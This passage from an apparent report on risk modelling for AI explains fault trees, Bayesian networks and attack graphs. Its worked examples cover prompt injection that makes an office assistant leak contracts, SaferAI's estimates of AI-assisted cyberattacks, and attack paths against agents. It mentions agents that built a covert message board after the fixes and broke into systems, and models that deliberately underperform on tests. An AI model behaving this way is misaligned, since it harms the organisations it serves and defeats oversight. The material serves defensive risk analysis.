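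Another of its results is wrong despite having a narrow interval. The preprint gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 90% interval of 1.75 to 1.96. It describes this as the severity once control has been lost, and takes it as a sign that measures to limit the damage would usually work. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the most likely inputs give a total of about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences.

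The preprint also finds that its 12.8% agrees with expert estimates. The agreement is weak support, since many of the inputs came from the same sources, including Carlsmith's report and a survey of AI researchers. Where those sources gave no figure for a safeguard, the author often inferred one from a general discussion.

### Does AI fit in a tree?

Fault trees work best when the top event is well defined and analysts can list the possible failures in advance. A damaged reactor core and a contract in an outsider's inbox are both well defined, but many of the outcomes people fear most from AI are not. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the method with a disinformation campaign that "successfully destabilizes a democratic election". Two experts could agree on every fact about an election and still disagree about whether it had been destabilized, so their probabilities would describe different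 events. "Loss of human control" has the same problem. An analyst could choose a narrower top event, such as a court annulling the result because of fabricated videos, but the tree would then leave out most of the ways to damage an election.

Listing the failures may be even harder. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, whereas general-purpose AI can be used for almost anything and can fail in ways that hide the error. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modeling such a system to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Unlike a mechanical part such as a valve, an AI agent may well look for another route when one closes.

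OpenAI's agents built a new message board out of folder names after the company made fixes to Artifactory. A fault tree based on the flaws known at the time would probably have had no branch for this. A broader basic event, such as "agents find some way to exchange messages", would have covered the new board, but its probability is much harder to estimate. Analysts of AI systems will often have to choose between specific failures whose probability they can estimate and general ones they are less likely to miss. Neither choice helps much with accidents in which every component works as designed.

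The usual reply is that a tree is useful before anyone assigns probabilities to it. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model clarifies assumptions, exposes gaps in the evidence and identifies bottlenecks, the steps that many routes depend on. Barrett and Baum similarly say their tree can help people decide what to monitor and where to intervene. The gates marked "AND/OR?" support this, because they identify a question about AI safety that matters more than any of the missing probabilities.

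The office assistant example supports this too. The company's risk register had no row for the blind spot, but in the fault tree it appears under both monitors. Reducing the tree to cut sets then shows, without any probabilities, that this one weakness defeats both monitors together.

The conclusion also holds if the list of failures is incomplete. If analysts later discover a new way for contracts to leave the company, the blind spot will still cause both monitors to fail. The total probability is less robust, because every missing route makes it too low. A high total from an incomplete tree can therefore justify action, but a low one is poor evidence that a system is safe.

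Touzet and colleagues suggest that cut sets can also help an organisation decide what to measure first. The shortest cut set is not always the most likely, though. With the numbers used here, the attack through the blind spot is three times as likely as the laptop theft, even though it needs three failures and the theft needs only two. The company could see from a tree without probabilities that its two monitors share a weakness, but it would need at least rough probabilities to decide whether to fix that weakness before encrypting its laptops.

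## What does a Bayesian network add, and what have AI risk studies found with one?

A fault tree is good at showing how an accident could happen. After a leak, the company with the office assistant could also use a Bayesian network to estimate, from one diagram, what probably caused the leak and how much each possible fix would help next time. A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows that form no loops. Each variable has a set of probabilities for each combination of its direct causes' states.

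Specialists call the variables nodes. When an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is the parent and the second is the child. The assistant's network has three nodes in a row:

jailbreak → tool misuse → exfiltration

Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists how likely the node is for each state of its parents. These tables use the numbers from the earlier example. A jailbreak has no parent, so its table has a single entry, 20%. Misuse has a 50% chance after a jailbreak and 2.5% otherwise, and exfiltration has a 40% chance after misuse and 0.23% otherwise.

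A missing arrow also represents an assumption. No arrow runs directly from jailbreak to exfiltration, because in the example a jailbreak affects exfiltration only through misuse. Assumptions like this greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. Listing the probability of every combination of 20 yes-or-no events would take more than a million numbers, while a network of those events in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 160.

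### Working back from a leak

Suppose the company learns that its contracts have leaked. Bayes' rule gives the probability that there was a jailbreak (J), given the exfiltration (E):

P(J|E) = P(J) × P(E|J) / P(E)

A jailbreak leads to exfiltration about 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.0023), and the overall chance of exfiltration is 5%. Observing exfiltration therefore raises the probability of a jailbreak from 20% to 0.2 × 0.201 / 0.05, or about 80%.

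Staff then check the assistant's logs. If they find that the assistant misused its tools, the probability of a jailbreak rises slightly, to 83%. If the logs rule out misuse, the probability drops to 11%, which is lower than before the leak, because a jailbreak would often have led to misuse. Once staff know whether misuse happened, the leak provides no further evidence about a jailbreak.

### Comparing possible fixes

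The company could also use the same network to work from causes to effects, changing one entry at a time and recalculating the chance of exfiltration, which starts at 5.0%.

| Entry | Now | Halved | Chance of exfiltration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 20% | 10% | 3.1% |
| Misuse after a jailbreak | 50% | 25% | 3.0% |
| Misuse without a jailbreak | 2.5% | 1.25% | 4.6% |
| Exfiltration after misuse | 40% | 20% | 2.6% |
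| Exfiltration without misuse | 0.23% | 0.115% | 4.9% |

Narrower permissions that halve misuse after a jailbreak would help about as much as a filter that halves jailbreaks, and a better check on outgoing messages would help slightly more. The last row also suggests that the company doesn't need to spend much time refining the 0.23% figure.

These comparisons work only if the arrows run from cause to effect. A network with both arrows reversed could reproduce every probability above, including the 80%, but anyone who used it to compare fixes would wrongly conclude that blocking outgoing messages prevents jailbreaks. Data on how often events occur together isn't always enough to determine which way the arrows should run, so whoever builds the network also has to know how the system works.

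### One cause behind several failures

A Bayesian network represents a common cause as a parent node with several children. The fault tree for the two monitors treated their shared blind spot as a basic event that either made both fail or had no effect. A parent node can have more than two states, and it can make a failure more likely without making it certain.

In the earlier example of crude and skilful attacks, the quality of the attack is the shared parent. One attack in ten is skilful, and each of the three safeguards misses 82% of skilful attacks and 2% of crude ones. Each time a safeguard misses an attack, that attack is more likely to be skilful, so the next safeguard is more likely to miss it too.

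| What has happened so far | Chance the attack is skilful | Chance the next safeguard misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| First safeguard missed it | 82% | 68% |
| First two missed it | 99% | 82% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives the 5.5% chance that all three safeguards miss. If staff already knew that an attack was skilful, seeing one safeguard fail would not change their estimate of whether the next would fail, because the quality of the attack is the only link between the safeguards in this example.

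### When the tables grow too large

A node with k yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2^k entries, one for each combination of the parents' values, so three parents require eight entries and ten require 1,024. Few experts could fill in 1,024 entries carefully, and nobody has data for most of the combinations.

A common shortcut is the noisy-OR gate. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own separate chance of producing the effect. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

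P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The product includes only the causes that are present. Suppose misuse leads to exfiltration 40% of the time, a dishonest employee 30% and a stolen laptop 5%. With misuse and a stolen laptop in the same year, the chance of exfiltration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95, or 43%. With all three causes, it is 60%. For ten causes, a modeler would need to estimate only ten numbers, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes.

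Analysts usually add one more number, called a leak term, to cover unlisted causes. In the assistant's network, the leak term is the 0.23% chance of exfiltration without misuse. The shortcut becomes inaccurate when causes strengthen one another, for example if a dishonest employee shows an attacker which wording the assistant obeys.

### When an effect feeds back

The stolen contracts could help the attacker write a more convincing email next time, so exfiltration might also make a jailbreak more likely. An arrow from exfiltration to jailbreak would create a loop, because each probability would depend on the other and neither could be calculated first.

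The usual solution is to make a separate copy of each node for each time period. An arrow can then run from exfiltration in January to a jailbreak in February, and no arrow runs backwards in time. A year of monthly copies turns three nodes into 36, but the probability tables can stay the same from month to month. The main new number is the chance of a jailbreak in the month after exfiltration.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack

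In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine Bayesian networks that estimate how much AI adds to the yearly cost of cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, which has six steps:

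1. Choose scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories allowed 560 combinations, and the team kept nine.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
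4. Choose tests of AI ability that could indicate how the factors will change.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI with a given test result.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

Multiplying the four factors gives the expected yearly loss. One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal and lock a firm's data and demand payment. Without AI, the estimates were 10 groups each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in losses a year.

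To estimate the chance of success, the models divide an attack into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which lists 14 attacker goals, such as getting in, gaining wider privileges and spreading to other machines. Each model includes only the steps whose failure would stop the attack. The team decided against mapping the possible attacks on a typical network in more detail, judging that no single network could represent a whole class of targets and that the experts would have to answer too many questions.

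Human experts worked on only one scenario, the ransomware attacks on small firms. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented specialists, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them.

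SaferAI combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. The published figures for the small-firm ransomware model come from 100,000 sets of values drawn at random from the estimated ranges.

### From a test score to a probability

The two tests were Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. Each factor that depends on AI has one of these tests as a parent. For example, the chance of breaking in depends on BountyBench, and the chance of spreading to other machines depends on Cybench.

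Some factors are only loosely related to the benchmark they are paired with. The size of the ransom depends on Cybench because the benchmark includes cryptography, though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark measures how well an AI can manipulate people, which matters a great deal for phishing. Giving a factor both benchmarks as parents might have helped, but each expert would then have had to make estimates for 25 combinations of levels instead of five levels.

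The state of each benchmark node is the hardest task the AI can solve, and the model assumes the AI can also solve every easier task. Actual results can contradict this assumption. The best agent on BountyBench at the time had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 for difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The model treats the agent as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. The agent had solved two of those 14 tasks and three much harder ones.

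### What the models found

SaferAI compared three levels of ability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a "saturated" AI that reliably solves every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. For the October 2025 level, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and an OpenAI agent's score of 12.5% on BountyBench. At that level, the models' estimated losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios.

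| Scenario | Attacker | Estimated losses with AI of October 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | An amateur | Higher, with the largest relative rise | AI helped write personal emails and research victims |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three criminals | Higher | More attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three criminals | Higher | At least one factor fell, but others outweighed it |
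| Flooding a company's website with traffic | About ten professionals | Higher | At least one factor fell, but others outweighed it |
| Ransomware against small firms | About ten professionals | Higher | More groups attacked, and more attacks succeeded |
| Ransomware against large firms | About ten professionals | Lower | Ransom payments fell |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | A leading state-level team | Higher | Successful attacks rose more than against large power companies |
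| Sabotage of a large power company | A leading state-level team | Higher | AI gave little help with sophisticated break-ins |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A top state's best unit | Lower | All four factors fell |

No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected that more attempts would attract the police. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this also varied between scenarios. Estimated losses were even higher at the saturated level.

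Murray and colleagues give detailed figures for ransomware against small firms. The figures below come from the simulated experts. Each cell shows the most likely value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Quantity | AI of October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group each year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
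| Expected yearly loss | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million with AI isn't directly comparable to the $102 million before AI. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the most likely result of a simulation, and the two methods can give very different results. For several steps, the range of values stretches far below the most likely one, and a single low value pulls down the whole product. Multiplying the most likely value for each step would give at least twice the 1.6% in the table. SaferAI's comparison of average losses shows an increase with AI, and the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase, in places more than ten times as large.

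The two decreases need some caution as well. In their written reasoning, the simulated experts said that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible. But they also tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the estimates without AI, and that alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, the models calculate it as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

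Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $10 million. The average is then $2.3 million. If an expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2 million, the average falls to $1.1 million. The estimated damage roughly halves, even though the expert has not predicted that better defences would help or that using AI would hurt the attackers. The increase in the other seven scenarios could be understated for the same reason.

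### Which level describes AI now?

The October 2025 level is out of date. Scores were rising quickly even before then. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half in autumn 2025.

Agents' actions since then suggest that the saturated level is a better guide to the present. In the scenario about a large power company, the simulated experts expected little help from the AI of October 2025, but thought that an AI able to solve every benchmark task could probably also carry out real break-ins. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had found and used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and had broken into Hugging Face.

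If models have saturated the benchmarks, the networks would give the same estimate for an AI that barely solves every task as for one that is far more capable, because "saturated" is the highest state a benchmark node can have. SaferAI's method calls for benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Replacing a benchmark that models have mastered requires consulting the experts again.

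Both levels describe AI in the hands of attackers who can use all of its abilities. The models leave out AI companies' safeguards and any security improvements defenders make in response, either of which could make the real losses lower.

### How the nine models treat dependence

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the models multiply the steps' conditional probabilities. The chain rule requires each probability to be conditional on the success of all earlier steps, but the experts estimated each one given only that the previous step had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because failure at any step ends the attack. That is right if completing a step requires completing all the earlier ones, and if the experts assume this when making their estimates. Otherwise, the estimate can be too low.

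Suppose an attack has nine steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 30% of the time.

| What the analyst takes into account at each step | Chance of passing all nine |
|---|---|
| None of the earlier steps | 1% |
| Only the step before | 6% |
| All the earlier steps | 19% |

An attacker who has passed one step has a 75% chance of being skilled, but one who has passed eight is almost certainly skilled. Skill probably varies less than this within each of SaferAI's scenarios, because each scenario specifies the type of attacker, but it still varies. When discussing ransomware groups, the human experts considered whether AI would help the weaker groups in the same tier more than the stronger ones.

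The benchmark score is a shared parent, so a more capable AI makes several steps easier at once. In the published results the score is fixed, so it does not link the steps, just as an attack's skill does not link the three safeguards once staff know that the attack is skilful. Other common causes, such as the attacker's skill or the victim's security budget, would need parents of their own. In the methodology, Murray and colleagues suggest adding a parent for skill, but the published networks rely on the benchmarks.

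SaferAI handled disagreement between experts better than the June 2026 estimate of losing control, which drew every input independently. SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at a time and draws every factor from that expert's answers. Suppose three steps must all happen, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance while another gives each 50%. Using the same expert for all three steps gives an overall chance of either 73% or 12.5%, with an average of 43%. Picking an expert afresh for each step would give an average of 34% and understate how much the experts disagree. Neither approach corrects a mistake that all the experts share.

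Where attackers have several routes to the same goal, the method assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, apart from any steps they share. This makes the estimated chance of success too high if the routes tend to work against the same targets. If two ways into a company each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51% if they are independent, but only 30% if both work against the same badly defended companies and fail against the rest. The gates that combine alternative methods also have no leak term to account for unlisted options, so the estimate is too low if attackers have such options.

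The models also omit the link between the number of attackers and their success rate, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people. Suppose it is equally likely that 10 groups succeed 5% of the time or that 30 groups succeed 15% of the time. If each group attacks once, the average number of successes is 2.5, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 2. But newcomers may be less skilled than established groups, which would lower the success rate, so the direction of this error is uncertain too.

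An attack in one of the nine scenarios can also trigger an attack in another. For example, criminals who steal passwords often sell them to ransomware groups. SaferAI used a rough estimate of the later damage instead of joining the networks, but suggests joining them in future.

If testers fail to bring out everything an AI can do, or if the AI deliberately does badly on the tests, every benchmark score will be too low, and so will all nine estimates of loss. Murray and colleagues expect that including this common cause in the networks would matter more than any other parameter.

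### A phishing network for setting thresholds

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different use for Bayesian networks. Their paper compared the laboratories' cyber thresholds and suggested using the networks to make such thresholds measurable. Their sample threshold is the point at which AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up, or transforms the threat rapidly or dramatically. This wording is hard to test directly, so they broke the threshold into narrower parts, such as finding software flaws, stealing passwords and manipulating people, and then developed one example, phishing.

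The phishing network has nodes for attackers, such as how well the AI writes and how believable the message is, and for defenders, such as email filtering and how quickly defences adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. In a network for a full threshold, the final node could have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and a regulator or developer could track how the probability of "intolerable" changes as new evidence comes in.

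Jackson and colleagues collected evidence that could supply the probabilities. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails that an automated AI system had researched and written. The rate was about the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing. The study also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones.

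Good writing may help a phishing email get past such a filter and also persuade the reader to click, which would make it a shared parent of both events. Multiplying the 2.75% of emails that get past the filter by the 54% click rate, which gives about 1.5%, would then underestimate how many succeed. Suppose half the emails are well written. The filter misses 5% of those, and people click on 90% of the ones they see. For the clumsy half, the figures are 0.5% and 18%. The averages are still 2.75% and 54%, but 2.3% of all the emails now succeed, about 50% more than the first estimate. Researchers would need to follow the same emails through both stages to find this, because separate tests of filters and employees would not reveal it.

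The Berkeley approach can also combine expert opinion with new data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. If an expert expects 30% of emails to succeed and the analyst gives that opinion the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 6 successes in 20. A trial in which 10 of 20 emails succeed then raises the estimate to 16 in 40, or 40%. More trials would gradually outweigh the original opinion.

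The phishing network is only an illustration. Jackson and colleagues describe their small networks as "toy" models and don't calculate the risk of crossing a threshold. They found plenty of evidence about phishing but no standard way of turning test results into probabilities. They also say that society should decide how much risk is intolerable. They point to more developed examples in other fields, including networks that model how an accident in one part of an industrial plant can spread to the rest.

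### Two uses of the same method

| | SaferAI | Berkeley group |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how much AI adds to losses | Show how close AI is to a threshold |
| Scope | Nine types of attack | One worked example, phishing |
| Final result | Expected loss in dollars a year | Whether an employee opens a malicious email |
| Defenders | Don't respond to AI | Have nodes of their own |
| Numbers | Estimates for every factor | No calculated risk |

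SaferAI gave up some of the distinctive abilities of Bayesian networks to get its numbers. Its networks can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but Murray and colleagues say the networks can't calculate how likely one step is given that another succeeded. An investigator therefore couldn't use them to work back from an event to its likely cause, as the company did with its network after the leak. The Berkeley group wants this kind of reasoning so that an observed attack would change the estimates of what AI can do. That would require many more conditional probabilities than SaferAI collected.

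The two approaches could still be combined. The Berkeley group's nodes for defenders would fill a gap in SaferAI's models, and SaferAI's dollar estimates could be used to set a threshold. In the methodology, Murray and colleagues give the example of a test score above which one could be 90% confident that expected damage would exceed $1 billion a year. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' estimates already imply a more than 5% chance that expected losses exceed $1 billion a year with the AI of October 2025, though this total includes losses that would occur without AI.

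Such a figure describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so a regulator shouldn't read it as the chance of one exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling those extreme losses separately, and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

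## Can attack graphs describe attacks on AI agents?

An attack differs from an accident because the attacker chooses what to try and changes plan when something fails. Security engineers therefore base their diagrams on the attacker's options.

The simplest kind of attack graph is the attack tree, which *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) described for general readers. It looks like a fault tree with the attacker's goal at the top. In Schneier's main example, the goal is to open a safe, and the attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. Each of these can have steps of its own, joined by "and" or "or".

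An analyst can give every step a cost and work upwards to the cost of the whole attack. The attacker takes the cheapest option where there is a choice, and costs add up where several steps are necessary. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the safe's combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the attacker switches to threats, which cost $60,000, so the attack becomes only $40,000 more expensive.

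### From trees to graphs

An attack graph maps the routes an attacker can take. Each step needs certain conditions and creates new ones. In 2002, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues showed how a computer could draw one automatically (paper reproduced in Longstaff and Wing, 2004, *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*). Their program represents a network as a "state", a complete list of what is true at one moment, such as which machines the attacker controls and whether an alarm has sounded. Each attack step changes one state into another. The program finds every state the attacker can reach that can still lead to the attacker's goal.

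Their test network had two target machines behind a firewall, an alarm system and four kinds of attack step. Its description allowed 2^91 states, but only 101 of them could occur, and the program built the graph in about five seconds. Adding two machines and four more kinds of step produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links, which took two hours to build.

The graph can also show which steps to prevent. A set of fixes stops the attacker if it removes at least one step from every route. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is always fast on large graphs. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that this is equivalent to the standard problem of choosing the fewest items that include at least one from every list in a collection. The paper also gives a faster method that may find a larger set than necessary, but only by a known margin.

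### Deriving the graph from rules

The tool MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) handles much larger networks. It starts from facts, such as which machines have known flaws and which can connect to each other, and applies general rules to them. One rule is that if a program has a flaw an outsider can exploit, and the attacker can reach that program over the network, then the attacker gains the program's privileges. MulVAL adds each conclusion to its facts and applies the rules again until nothing new follows. The attack graph records which facts led to each conclusion.

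MulVAL analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 16 seconds. It is this fast because it assumes that an attacker never loses access they have gained. The order of steps then doesn't matter, so MulVAL can keep one growing list of facts instead of tracking every sequence of states.

Ou and colleagues also tried it on part of a real network with about 700 users. A scan found four flaws on the workstations, three of which only someone already on the machine could exploit. The administrators fixed the one that let an outsider in and left the other three, because fixing them would have meant restarting machines in use.

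MulVAL did badly in a more demanding test. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, built networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines, and gave two teams of security professionals two days to break in.

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Full takeover impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

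The vulnerability scanner had missed the flaws that the teams used on all 34 of the "impossible" machines. MulVAL also assumed that a remotely exploited flaw gives an attacker only an ordinary user's access, but these flaws gave full control. After both errors were corrected by hand, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers. The 74 machines that survived despite the prediction are harder to interpret, because the teams might have taken some of them with a third day. But MulVAL was clearly wrong about the 34 machines, mostly because of incorrect data about the flaws rather than faulty logic.

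### A graph for the office assistant

Suppose the company's assistant can now also create public links to files and read documents that suppliers upload. A small graph of how the contracts could leak has six steps.

| Step | Conditions it needs | Condition it creates |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious email arrives | The assistant reads outside email | Hidden instructions reach the assistant |
| A malicious document arrives | The assistant reads suppliers' documents | Hidden instructions reach the assistant |
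| The assistant obeys | Hidden instructions reach the assistant | The attacker directs the assistant |
| The assistant opens the contracts | The attacker directs it, and it has access to the contracts folder | The assistant holds the text of the contracts |
| The assistant sends a message | It holds the text, and can write to outsiders without approval | The contracts reach an outsider |
| The assistant creates a public link | It holds the text, and can create public links | The contracts reach an outsider |

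The two ways in and two ways out make four routes, all of which pass through the contracts folder, so removing the assistant's access to that folder closes them all. If staff need the assistant to look things up in contracts, the company can instead close both ways out by requiring a person to approve outside messages and switching off public links. Either fix works even if the assistant sometimes obeys a stranger, which is the condition the company has least control over.

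A Bayesian attack graph adds probabilities by turning the conditions into the nodes of a Bayesian network. Each step has a probability of succeeding once its conditions hold. If a step needs several conditions, all of them must hold. If several steps can create the same condition, the noisy-OR formula combines their probabilities. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) counted more than 30 ways of modeling attacks with loop-free diagrams, and Bayesian networks were already among the best known.

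Suppose that over a year there is a 40% chance that hidden instructions arrive by email and a 10% chance that they arrive in a document. The assistant then obeys with a 50% chance and finds the contracts with an 80% chance. Sending them works half the time, and a public link works 30% of the time. At least one way in opens with a chance of 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%, and at least one way out with a chance of 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%. The chance that the contracts get out is:

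0.46 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.65 ≈ 12%

| Change | Routes left | Chance the contracts get out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12.0% |
| Stop reading suppliers' documents | 2 | 10.4% |
| Switch off public links | 2 | 9.2% |
| Require approval of outside messages | 2 | 5.5% |
| Remove access to the contracts folder | 0 | 0% |

Three of the changes close two routes each, but requiring approval for outside messages helps far more than the other two. The figures assume that the approver catches every bad message. The graph also has to include what the routes share, because a single refusal by the assistant blocks all four. Treating the routes as independent would ignore this and give 15%.

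The 0% in the last row covers only the routes in the graph. An assistant that can't open the folder might still ask a colleague to send the contracts, and the graph doesn't include that step.

Sheyner and colleagues calculated probabilities differently, by assuming that the attacker always picks the best next move. Using arbitrary detection rates, they found that the intruder had a 20% chance of reaching the database machine unnoticed. Monitoring the traffic between the two machines cut this to 2.5%, while a monitor on the target itself cut it only to 16%. Their method suits a determined attacker who knows the network, whereas a Bayesian attack graph with fixed probabilities suits a stream of attackers who try whatever they have.

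### Scores for single flaws

Most security teams decide what to fix by scoring each software flaw, usually with the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS, 2023) from FIRST, an international association of security teams. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 separates damage to the flawed system from damage to other systems, so it can partly account for consequences further along an attack chain.

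Under the vulnerability chaining section of FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), an analyst can score several flaws together when one attack uses them all. The analyst must first work out that the flaws fit together, which is what an attack graph shows. The score measures severity, not the chance that anyone will complete the chain. According to IBM's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, FIRST advises against using a CVSS score in place of a full risk assessment.

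OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, has adapted CVSS for AI agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), released in March 2026, starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds an amount for what the agent can do. Assessors give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features, including autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and contact with other agents. The added amount is:

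(10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten features / 10) × threat multiplier

Suppose a flaw in the office assistant has a CVSS score of 6.0, the ten features add up to 6, and the threat multiplier is 1. This adds 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 to the CVSS score, for a total of 8.4 before any adjustment for safeguards. If the company then removes access to the contracts folder and the assessor lowers the score for tools from 1 to 0.5, the total falls to 8.2. Both totals are in the "high" band, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so the flaw's priority would stay the same even though the change closed every route in the graph. The assessor could also lower the CVSS part, because the flaw now exposes less, but would have to know about the routes to do so.

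OWASP warns that agents can chain flaws on their own, lists cascading failures among its ten core risks, and asks assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent could reach. But it still scores each finding separately. Two flaws that are harmless apart but disastrous together each get a somewhat higher score because they belong to a powerful agent, and so do two unrelated flaws. I would use these scores to sort a long list of findings, and an attack graph to decide which permission to remove.

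### Five common paths

Attack graphs for ordinary networks draw on long catalogues of known flaws, but researchers are still working out the typical steps in attacks on AI agents. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) reviewed research from 2023 to 2025 and proposed five reference paths that they say capture most observed attacks.

| Path | What happens |
|---|---|
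| Direct prompt to tool | A user's input gets the agent to misuse a tool |
| Outside content to tool | Instructions in a web page, file or email get the agent to misuse a tool |
| From one tool to another | Misusing one tool sets up the misuse of another |
| Poisoned knowledge base | False or malicious material enters a store of documents, and the agent retrieves it later |
| From agent to agent | A compromised agent passes malicious messages to others |

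The assistant's four routes all follow the second path. Each step in the third path can look harmless alone, as the requests in the GTG-1002 campaign did. In the fourth path, the damage can come long after the planting, so an investigator who looks only at the day of the leak may miss the cause.

The evidence for the paths is uneven. Dehghantanha and Homayoun graded the studies they reviewed and found that the evidence on attacks through tools and retrieved documents was mostly peer-reviewed, while the evidence on defences against attacks that spread between agents came largely from preprints. The paths also have no probabilities, so they are better as a checklist for drawing a graph than as a model of risk.

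One proposed measurement, "privilege-escalation distance", is the smallest number of steps between anything an outsider controls and an action that needs special permission. A larger number is meant to indicate more barriers. The distance is easy to calculate but can mislead. An attack with four steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 66% of the time, while a one-step attack may succeed only 2% of the time despite its shorter distance. Switching off public links would also leave the assistant's distance unchanged, because the route through email is just as short.

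An attack graph can include both ordinary security flaws and attacks on models. In 2021 Ron Bitton and colleagues extended the attack-graph tool MulVAL to cover attacks on machine-learning systems, so an analyst can trace a route from a conventional break-in to a corrupted model. This helps with systems whose components are fixed, but agents that act on free text raise other difficulties.

### When a step works only some of the time

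In ordinary software, whether an attack step works usually depends on whether the program has a particular flaw, so a step that succeeds once will probably succeed again. A language model's output is normally partly random, so the model may ignore a hidden instruction on one attempt and follow the same instruction on the next.

Suppose testers try an attack once on each of many systems, and it works 2% of the time. That rate isn't enough to calculate how often an attacker who can try 100 times on one system would succeed.

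| Where the 2% comes from | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every try has its own 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half the systems have a 4% chance per try, the rest none | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| One system in 50 always obeys, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The first row, 1 − 0.98^100, assumes that the tries are independent, and the last row assumes that they are completely dependent. An analyst who assigns the step a 2% probability in an attack graph could therefore be about right or too low by a factor of more than 40. Testing each system once can't distinguish the three cases, and even ten tries per system would barely separate the first two.

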